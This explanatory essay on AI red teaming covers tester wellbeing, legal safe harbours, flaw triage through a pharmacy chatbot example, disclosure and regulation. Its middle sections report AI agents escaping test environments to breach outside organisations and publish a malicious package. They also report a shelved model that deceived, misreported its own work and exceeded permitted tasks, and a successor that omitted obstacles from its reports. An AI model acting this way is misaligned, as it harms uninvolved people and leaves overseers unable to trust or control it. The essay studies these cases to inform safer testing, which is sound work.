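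| Measure | Moderators | Comparison group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | 5.3% | 0% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 15.8% | 0% |

Questionnaires identified five moderators with probable PTSD, but interviewers diagnosed only one. The paper estimates that moderators were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but that depends on three cases among the moderators and none in the comparison group. The study also didn't measure anyone's health before they started the job, so it can't show that moderation caused the illness. The findings justify precautions for testers but can't be used to predict how many will become ill.

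### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Researchers have proposed many safeguards for testers. Most of the evidence for them is correlational and comes from moderators and other content workers, and some proposals rest only on an analogy with another profession.

| Safeguard | Evidence so far | What nobody has shown for AI testers |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings and informed consent | Content workers asked for better warnings | That warnings reduce distress |
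| Screening, with other tasks on offer | A content worker recommended it | That screening identifies those at risk |
| Limits on hours | Longer exposure was associated with worse sleep | What limit is safe |
| Rotation between subjects | Researchers recommend varied caseloads for social workers | That rotation helps |
| Support from colleagues | Moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed | That an organised scheme has the same effect |
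| Professional counselling | Mixed results among moderators | Which kind helps |
| Leaving the role behind after a session | Actors use this practice | That it works for testers |
| Better pay and health cover | Some contract workers could not afford care | That either reduces distress |

The evidence for limiting hours is better than for most other protective measures, but still inconsistent. In the *AURA* survey, weekly exposure had a correlation of 0.36 with poor sleep, so it accounted for about 13% of the variation in sleep quality. Gauthier and colleagues found that daily hours did not reliably predict PTSD or depression. They suggest that employers' limits left too little variation in hours to detect an effect, since most moderators spent about four hours a day or less on distressing material. Their study also found an association between poor workplace culture and depression, so shorter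 hours may not be enough protection where the culture is poor.

A limit on each tester's hours also affects how many testers are needed. If the pharmacy chain needs 60 hours of testing on poisoning and suicide within 15 working days, and limits each tester to an hour and a half of it a day, one person can complete 22.5 hours, so the chain will need three testers. If it has budgeted for only one, it will probably stop enforcing the limit as the launch approaches.

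Counselling is the most common form of support offered and the hardest to assess. Pendse and colleagues describe a study in which moderators with access to mental health services were less distressed, but those who used the services were not significantly better off. People who seek help may be more distressed to begin with, which would hide a benefit. All nine red teamers in the *AURA* survey had access to professional support, and five used it. Workers may stay away because they fear that a counsellor will report to their employer, or because they can't spare the time. Gillespie and colleagues therefore argue that the DEF CON competition can't be assumed to have been safe just because nobody used its on-call therapists.

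Some of the cheaper ideas also seem worth trying. Pendse and colleagues suggest that testers use a separate account or chat application for attacks, which may help them leave the role behind as actors do after a performance. An *AURA* interviewee found it reassuring to work from prepared prompts because someone else had come up with them. Prepared prompts would protect testers but leave them less free to explore.

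Automation can reduce how much people have to read. But *Locating Risk* (2025), a study of how task designers disclose the risks of labelling work, observes that workers increasingly receive the sensitive material as machines take over routine labelling. Testers could likewise spend fewer hours reading but see worse content.

Testers are entitled to consent, fair pay and the right to stop even if these don't reduce distress, so the lack of trials is a weak reason to deny them. Consent also requires a real choice. A pharmacist whose manager asks her to play a suicidal customer may agree because she fears losing her job. The pharmacy chain should describe the material in advance and let her choose another subject without giving a reason or losing pay. This choice is particularly important for people asked to test for prejudice against their own group, given the distress that Kim and colleagues'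 Korean participants reported.

### Permission to test

Independent testers face a different risk, because a company can close their accounts or sue them. Its terms of service normally bind users to a usage policy that forbids seeking harmful outputs, which red teaming often involves. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney suspended researchers' accounts during work in the public interest. In one case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work.

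According to Longpre and colleagues, fear of losing their accounts leads researchers to delay their work, choose milder subjects or share findings only with close contacts. As a result, the public learns least about the most sensitive flaws. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among researchers who chose to do such work anyway, so it leaves out anyone too worried to start and can't show how common the problem is.

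The paper asked companies for two commitments. One was a **legal safe harbour**, a promise not to sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows the company's published rules for reporting flaws. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. In the United States, the promise would cover claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which concerns unauthorised access to computers, and under the part of copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections.

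Under a **technical safe harbour**, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would offer an independently reviewed access programme and a transparent appeals process, and would restore wrongly suspended accounts. Universities or non-profit organisations could approve researchers in advance, so that the company could not simply favour researchers it has ties to.

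The legal commitment would be hard for criminals to exploit by claiming to be researchers, because it protects people according to what they did. Someone who stole data would not qualify. The technical commitment is harder to apply, because a company has to decide whether to suspend an account before it knows what the user intends. Advance approval helps, but a company could still choose only uncritical partners. Neither commitment protects testers from criminal prosecution, which matters when the output itself is illegal, as some images are. Longpre and colleagues want governments to provide guidance and, where appropriate, protection for such cases.

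Before the paper came out, OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour from security research to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the exact scope remained unclear. AI companies have also supported public contests, including the prompt injection contest that was still running new rounds in August 2026. A contest permits testers to attack particular targets in particular ways. It is less useful to researchers who want to study questions the organisers didn't choose, which was the main concern of the 2024 proposal.

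These rules matter in practice to the pharmacy chain because its chatbot runs on another company's model, and that company could mistake hundreds of messages about poisoning for misuse. The chain should get written permission before testing starts, and the permission should cover outside testers as well as employees.

### People who never agreed to take part

In July and August 2026, two AI companies and a British government institute announced that their tests of AI agents' hacking abilities had reached people and organisations not involved in the tests. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Willison (2026), a software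 developer, quotes Anthropic's disclosure that it found three incidents, involving six runs, among the 141,006 runs it examined.

IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that one model reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's live data, and another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded within an hour. The earliest cases dated from April, but Anthropic notified the organisations only on 27 July, after its review. Two of them had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

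The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it (AISI, 2026). In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISI's finding that 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm.

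Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and 10 in 122 is about 8%, but the two rates are not comparable. Anthropic's total covers a large archive of tests, many of which may have given the model no internet access, whereas AISI's covers a single evaluation with internet access. Neither rate can be used to estimate the risk from a different test.

#### Who was responsible

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its own models reached the internet because a contractor's test environment was misconfigured, whereas AISI had given the model internet access on purpose. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names the contractor as Irregular and reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI thought its own incident might have happened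 partly because it had disabled some of the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities and had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

The distinction matters for preventing another incident, but it matters much less to the affected organisations, which had agreed to neither test. Anthropic said the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. This may reassure customers, but it doesn't reduce the company's responsibility, because it deliberately ran the tests without those safeguards. An organisation that removes a protection for a test should make sure something else protects outsiders. A contract can divide the work and the cost between a developer and its contractor, but it shouldn't leave each assuming the other has checked the connection.

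The safe harbour proposal provides a useful standard. It requires independent researchers to stay within the systems they have permission to test, and to stop and report it at once if they come across other people's data. Anthropic's tests did not meet the first condition, and Anthropic could not report breaches it had not noticed. AISI's incident also broke that condition, but its monitoring revealed the problem within days. Companies that expect independent researchers to meet these conditions should also meet them in their own tests.

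As far as AISI knows, no one came to harm in its incident, but the people targeted didn't know they were part of an experiment, so they could not have consented to it. Their safety depended on the attempts failing. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AISI asked readers to interpret the incident with caution, and that neither model was commercially available in the configuration tested. The incident is therefore limited evidence of what an ordinary customer's agent would do, but it does show that such tests need considerable care. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that AISI has since changed its testing procedures.

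### Realistic tests and contained ones

Evaluators have reason to connect agents to the internet, because customers' agents will use real websites and an imitation may lack the services or complications that cause a failure. An agent may also behave differently if it treats its surroundings as artificial. In Anthropic's incidents, one model stopped after identifying its target as real, while another continued. A test against an imitation target could not have revealed that difference.

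But realistic tests put some of the risk on outsiders, and that risk grows with the number of runs. If each run had an independent 8% chance of an unsanctioned action, as in AISI's evaluation, 50 runs would have about a 99% chance of producing at least one. Containment can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's models left an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

The sensible default is to contain the test, and to connect the agent to real systems only when the evaluator can name a question that they can't answer with simulated ones. The evaluator can then restrict the agent to systems whose owners have agreed, watch the connection while the test runs, and decide in advance who may stop it. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, because owners who have agreed to an attack may be better prepared than others, but that is reasonable when the alternative is to experiment on people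 without asking them.

The pharmacy chain can get most of the realism it needs by testing on a copy of its records system filled with invented customers and prescriptions. It should also disconnect the refill service so that a test order doesn't send medicine to a real address. The copy may not have the same faults as the live system, however, so the chain may want to run a final test on the live one. It could limit that test to the records of a few employees who volunteer, provided that employees can refuse without their managers finding out.

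## From findings to fixes, releases and public accounts

Two weeks before launch, the pharmacy chain's testers report two flaws in the chatbot. In 20% of attempts, it told a carer who asked about a relative's refill that the patient would have to write in personally (flaw A). In 0.5% of attempts, it recommended ibuprofen despite having been told that the customer took warfarin (flaw B). The chain's staff consider A mild and B serious. They now have to reproduce each flaw, rate it, make someone responsible for it, fix it or accept the risk, retest the chatbot, and decide whom to tell. They can do all of this without consulting any carers or warfarin users.

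### Reproducing and ranking the flaws

An engineer usually tries to reproduce a flaw before anyone spends money on it. In 20 tries, she has about a 99% chance of seeing flaw A again but only about a 10% chance of seeing flaw B. She would need about 600 tries for a 95% chance of seeing B. If she closes the report on B after 20 failed tries, she will have dismissed the more serious flaw because it is rare. The tester who found B could object and point to the transcript, but a customer who tested for one afternoon probably won't be there to do so.

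The staff then have to decide which flaw to fix first. A severity scale can place A and B at different levels, but the staff also need to know how many mild failures are as bad as one grave one. One simple method is to multiply each flaw's frequency by a weight for its severity. If A has a weight of 1, the ranking depends on the weight they give B:

| Weight of B | Score for A | Score for B | Fix first |
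|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.1 | A |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Tie |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.5 | B |

A and B tie at a weight of 40 because A is 40 times as frequent. The staff therefore only have to agree on whether one dangerous recommendation is worse than 40 carers being turned away, not on an exact weight. Most people would probably say it is. But a carer might reply that A is not mild, because her father can't type and will run out of his heart medicine if she can't order it. Whoever rated A as mild may never have managed another person's prescriptions.

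The frequencies are also open to challenge, since they come from testers who were trying to find failures. Suppose one customer in ten writes on a relative's behalf and one in a hundred mentions a blood thinner. If the chatbot fails these customers as often as it failed the testers, A affects 2% of all customers and B affects 0.005%. A is then 400 times as frequent as B, so it ranks first even if B has a weight of 100. The chain can check its records for how many customers mention a blood thinner, but it can't find the right weight there.

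The chain could refuse to launch with any known fault that could kill someone, instead of weighing the two flaws against each other. This is also a value judgement, but customers would find it easier to understand and dispute than a weight of 100. The chain would still need to say when it considers a fault fixed.

### Fixing a flaw or accepting it

Each flaw should be assigned to someone who has the power to fix it. The chain's engineers wrote the instructions that make the chatbot turn carers away, so they can change them. Flaw B may come from the underlying language model, which belongs to another company. The engineers can add a filter that blocks painkiller recommendations once a customer has mentioned a blood thinner, but they can't retrain the model. If the chain assigns B to an engineer who has no say over the launch date, she can only choose fixes that take less than two weeks.

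Accepting a risk is sometimes reasonable. The chain might launch with flaw A and show carers a telephone number until it rebuilds the refill service. The manager who accepts the risk should write down the reason, the date the decision expires, and what would reopen it sooner, such as ten complaints in a week. Otherwise a temporary decision can become permanent. Because the manager doesn't bear the risk, carers should at least have the chance to say whether the telephone line would help them.

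After a fix, the two flaws need very different amounts of retesting. If flaw A still occurred 20% of the time, 14 clean attempts in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Reaching the same confidence for flaw B takes about 600 clean attempts. A team that marks both flaws as fixed after rerunning each failed conversation ten times has some evidence about A but almost none about B.

The retest should include new wording, such as a customer calling warfarin her "heart pill", because an engineer can write a filter that works only on the reported conversation. It should also include harmless questions from people on blood thinners, because a filter that reacts to the word "warfarin" may refuse to tell them when the shop opens. Someone other than the engineer who wrote the fix should choose these questions, and people who take the medicine would be good at it.

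### Why findings meet resistance

The pharmacy's staff in this example want to fix the chatbot, but in real organisations testers may find that colleagues would rather not hear about a serious flaw. *Organization Matters* is based on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. They included testers at technology companies and outsourcing firms, engineers who did red teaming alongside their main job, and university researchers. Their average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience of the work.

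Red teaming often started late. Eleven participants described red teaming that began after the software had been built, and four described it as starting just before release. By then, fixing a problem in the basic design is expensive and delays the product. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that they should let the defending blue team win to avoid trouble later.

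Another tester's team got into a weather prediction system through a back door and could pause the sensors linked to its AI model. The team also generated false reports of weather disasters with some entertaining touches, which the leadership at first thought might help promote the product on social media. When the leaders understood the implications, they angrily ordered the attacks to stop. The defenders could not repair the flaw because it lay in the system's architecture.

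Red teams also had few people and little standing. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers on the blue team. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A participant at an e-commerce company said managers gradually moved women into testing for AI-generated pornography, partly because they thought women were less likely to quit. People in such positions can report a flaw but will find it hard to insist that a product director delay a launch to fix it.

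Working closely with the developers who have to make the repairs may help, but the interviews suggest that it also has drawbacks. One participant said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for bugs in that process and become less creative. Another had a manager who told testers to avoid any strategy already documented online, on the assumption that engineers would have fixed it, so nobody would find out whether they had.

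Contact with users was much rarer. When the interviewers asked whom the testing was meant to protect, they got vague answers, such as teenagers or customers in general. One company consulted psychologists about a therapy chatbot, but its users still found the standard psychological questionnaires confusing or unsatisfactory when an AI system sent them. More encouragingly, if a person testing the chatbot showed signs of distress, the team offered a face-to-face conversation and arranged for a counsellor to follow up.

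The study recommends red teaming throughout development and combining it with research on users. This is sensible, but the study doesn't compare early with late testing, so it can't show that early findings get fixed more often. The researchers also recruited some participants through other participants and heard almost entirely from testers. A product director might describe the same disputes differently, for example as a tester making impossible demands a week before launch. The interviews therefore can't show how common the resistance is, and a large company with an established team, such as Microsoft, may have less of it. Managers can still use the interviews to identify specific things to check, such as whether a tester can take a finding to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the release date.

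### A release that OpenAI stopped

Test results sometimes stop a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

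Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to put in less effort when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this greater persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. A customer who judged the model only by how many tasks it finished might well have preferred it to the version already on sale.

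The press accounts describe internal safety tests but don't make clear whether these included deliberate attacks on the model by people or programs. The case is therefore good evidence that testing can stop a release, but weaker evidence that red teaming can.

The public could verify very little of this at the time. Anyone could see that the model didn't come out in October and could read Jain's explanation. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but that the original Wall Street Journal report did not name them. Outsiders couldn't rerun the tests, see how far the model fell short, or check whether OpenAI had held earlier models to the same standard. The headlines also left the model's status unclear, since Mint's described a pause, while Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1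 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, described a cancellation.

There is still good reason to believe OpenAI's basic account. The announcement came a day before its annual developer conference, when a company would normally want a new product to show, and an admission against the speaker's own interest is more credible than a statement that a model has passed.

OpenAI published more about the models it did release. In its safety overview of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI described a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. Readers can at least ask how the simulation worked and who or what raised the flags.

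The missing results matter more in light of GPT-6.1's successor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after scrapping the earlier update. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 17 November, has a section on "blocker deception". The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's finding that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

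This resembles one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1, which was in how the model described its work to users. OpenAI may still have had a sound reason to release GPT-6.2 if it reported its work much more honestly than GPT-6.1 did. Without GPT-6.1's results, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 was an improvement or OpenAI accepted a similar risk.

The card also includes outside testers' results, which lets readers see where these conflict with OpenAI's own and debate why. According to the commentator thezvi, OpenAI's tests of biological capabilities found little change since GPT-6 Astra, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, and thezvi suspects that this lowered its scores on some tests.

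### Telling other people about a flaw

The pharmacy chain has to decide whom to tell about flaw B outside its own staff. The model's developer needs to know, because other businesses may have built chatbots on the same model, and the chain's filter doesn't protect their customers.

A useful report on an AI flaw includes the full conversation, the model version, any settings and filters, and the number of attempts and failures. Because the output varies from run to run, a screenshot or a statement like "the chatbot recommended ibuprofen to someone on warfarin" is of little use to the developer on its own. An engineer who knew that the model had failed three times in 600 attempts would not give up after 20. The report should also state who could be harmed and how, which a pharmacist can explain better than the engineer.

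In computer security, a person who finds a weakness commonly tells the vendor privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, makes it less likely that criminals will use the weakness before it is fixed. It suits a flaw that lets a stranger read other people's prescriptions at a pharmacy chain. The finder and the chain could agree on a publication date and leave the exact wording of the attack out of the published version.

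Flaw B is different because it has no attacker. A customer who learns that the chatbot loses earlier mentions of blood thinners can mention warfarin again or call a pharmacist, while a criminal gains almost nothing from the news. If the chatbot is already in use, secrecy mostly protects the chain's reputation. The chain should therefore warn customers about B at once, even if it keeps quiet about a security flaw until it has a fix.

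People outside the chain may find flaws too. A customer who gets a dangerous answer needs an address for reporting it, a reply within a stated time, and an explanation if the people in the chain decide to do nothing. Researchers also need to know that they won't lose their accounts for reporting a flaw, which was the purpose of the safe harbours described earlier.

Findings may not reach other developers even when the testing goes well, as happened when NIST left the CAMLIS results unpublished. They may also not get from companies to regulators. Two of the university researchers in *Organization Matters* said that researchers like them often report findings directly to the regulators of the models they test. Companies largely avoided this. They had some reason to, since a regulator may punish the company that reports a flaw and never hear about the same flaw at its competitors. A regulator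 that wants candid reports should treat a company that promptly discloses a flaw more leniently than one that conceals it.

### What the law requires

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial tests. These models are broadly the most capable ones, whose failures could affect people on a large scale. The tests are part of a wider duty to evaluate the models with up-to-date methods, and are meant to identify and reduce systemic risks. Providers must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the authorities without undue delay.

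The article doesn't require providers to consult affected people, let them test the model, or give them a say in its release. It applies to the model's provider, so a pharmacy that only builds a chatbot on such a model would not normally have this duty. Even if it did, Flaw A would be unlikely to count as a systemic risk, however many carers the chatbot turned away.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. With some exceptions, its chapter on safety and security expects independent outsiders to evaluate a model as well as the provider's own staff. The chapter lists community consultations and interviews with lay people as ways to gather information about a risk, but it doesn't require them, and a provider can choose literature reviews and expert panels instead. The code also expects providers to publish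 summaries of their safety reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the authorities may know considerably more than the public.

Illinois SB 315 uses another legal tool, the audit. An auditor compares what a company did with a standard, and can catch a developer that promised a retest and never ran it. Whether audits give affected people a say depends on what the standard covers. If a company's safety plan promises 600 retests of flaw B and never mentions carers, an auditor can find that the company fully complied with its plan while flaw A remains.

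A legal duty can narrow the testing. *Organization Matters* describes an outside expert who tested a government chatbot with a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet. The testers wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of the terms. The list makes compliance easy to check, but a harmful reply that avoids every listed term will pass.

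An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company would avoid being the least compliant but aim to be the second least, because violations were common and regulators were unlikely to single it out. This is one person's account of one company, but the strategy is rational if regulators pursue only the worst offender. More testing requirements alone would not change that. Random inspections might, because the second-worst company could then be inspected too.

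### Can red teaming make a company accountable?

In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a 2023 policy brief from the research institute Data & Society, Friedler, Singh and colleagues argue that red teaming cannot provide accountability by itself. They think it is a good way to find specific technical weaknesses if everyone can agree on what counts as a failure. They doubt that it can deal with harms that depend on how people use a system in society, and they reject its use as a seal of approval.

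Friedler and colleagues' main example is the DEF CON competition, which some of them attended. Each of its 21 challenges drew more than 1,000 submissions, and judges accepted about half of submissions overall as showing a real weakness. The challenge to extract a hidden credit card number drew over 2,000 submissions, of which more than 1,000 succeeded. But the researchers say the exercise could not find failures that nobody had thought of, because the organisers had fixed the challenges in advance.

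The argument holds if accountability means that a company must explain its decisions to people who can question them and impose consequences. A red team can give those people facts, but it can't make the company answer them. A finding alone may achieve little. After testers proved that they could interrupt the weather software, the leadership responded by stopping the test.

OpenAI acted on GPT-6.1 Astra's results without any outside body forcing it to, but it also wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. If it had released the model, the public might never have learned how the model did on those two evaluations. The case shows that a company can restrain itself, which is valuable, but customers had no way to require it to.

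The brief is less convincing in its claim that contested ideas such as fairness are poor subjects for red teaming. The Korean graduates who tested chatbots for prejudice against regional universities found specific replies that a developer could correct. Similarly, the pharmacy could test whether carers get refills as often as other customers. Such a test can't settle whether the service is fair, but it gives people on both sides a concrete result to discuss.

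Friedler and colleagues want developers to combine red teaming with impact assessments, external audits and public consultation. These methods can fail in the same way, since the chain could write an impact assessment that nobody reads, or consult carers and ignore them. The objection Friedler and colleagues raise therefore applies to any method that a company controls from start to finish, and adding more such methods would not answer it.

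Their practical conditions do more to shift that control. They ask for outside access to the system, disclosure of what testers find, and a way for people to obtain redress if the system is already in use. They also want staff and money for repairs in place before the exercise starts. For the pharmacy, this would mean reserving engineers' time before the first attack, so that fixing flaw B doesn't compete with the launch for that time. The chain could also give a patients' organisation its findings on both flaws and its reasons for fixing or accepting each. Its contract with the organisation could require it to delay the launch if they can't settle a dispute over a potentially fatal fault.
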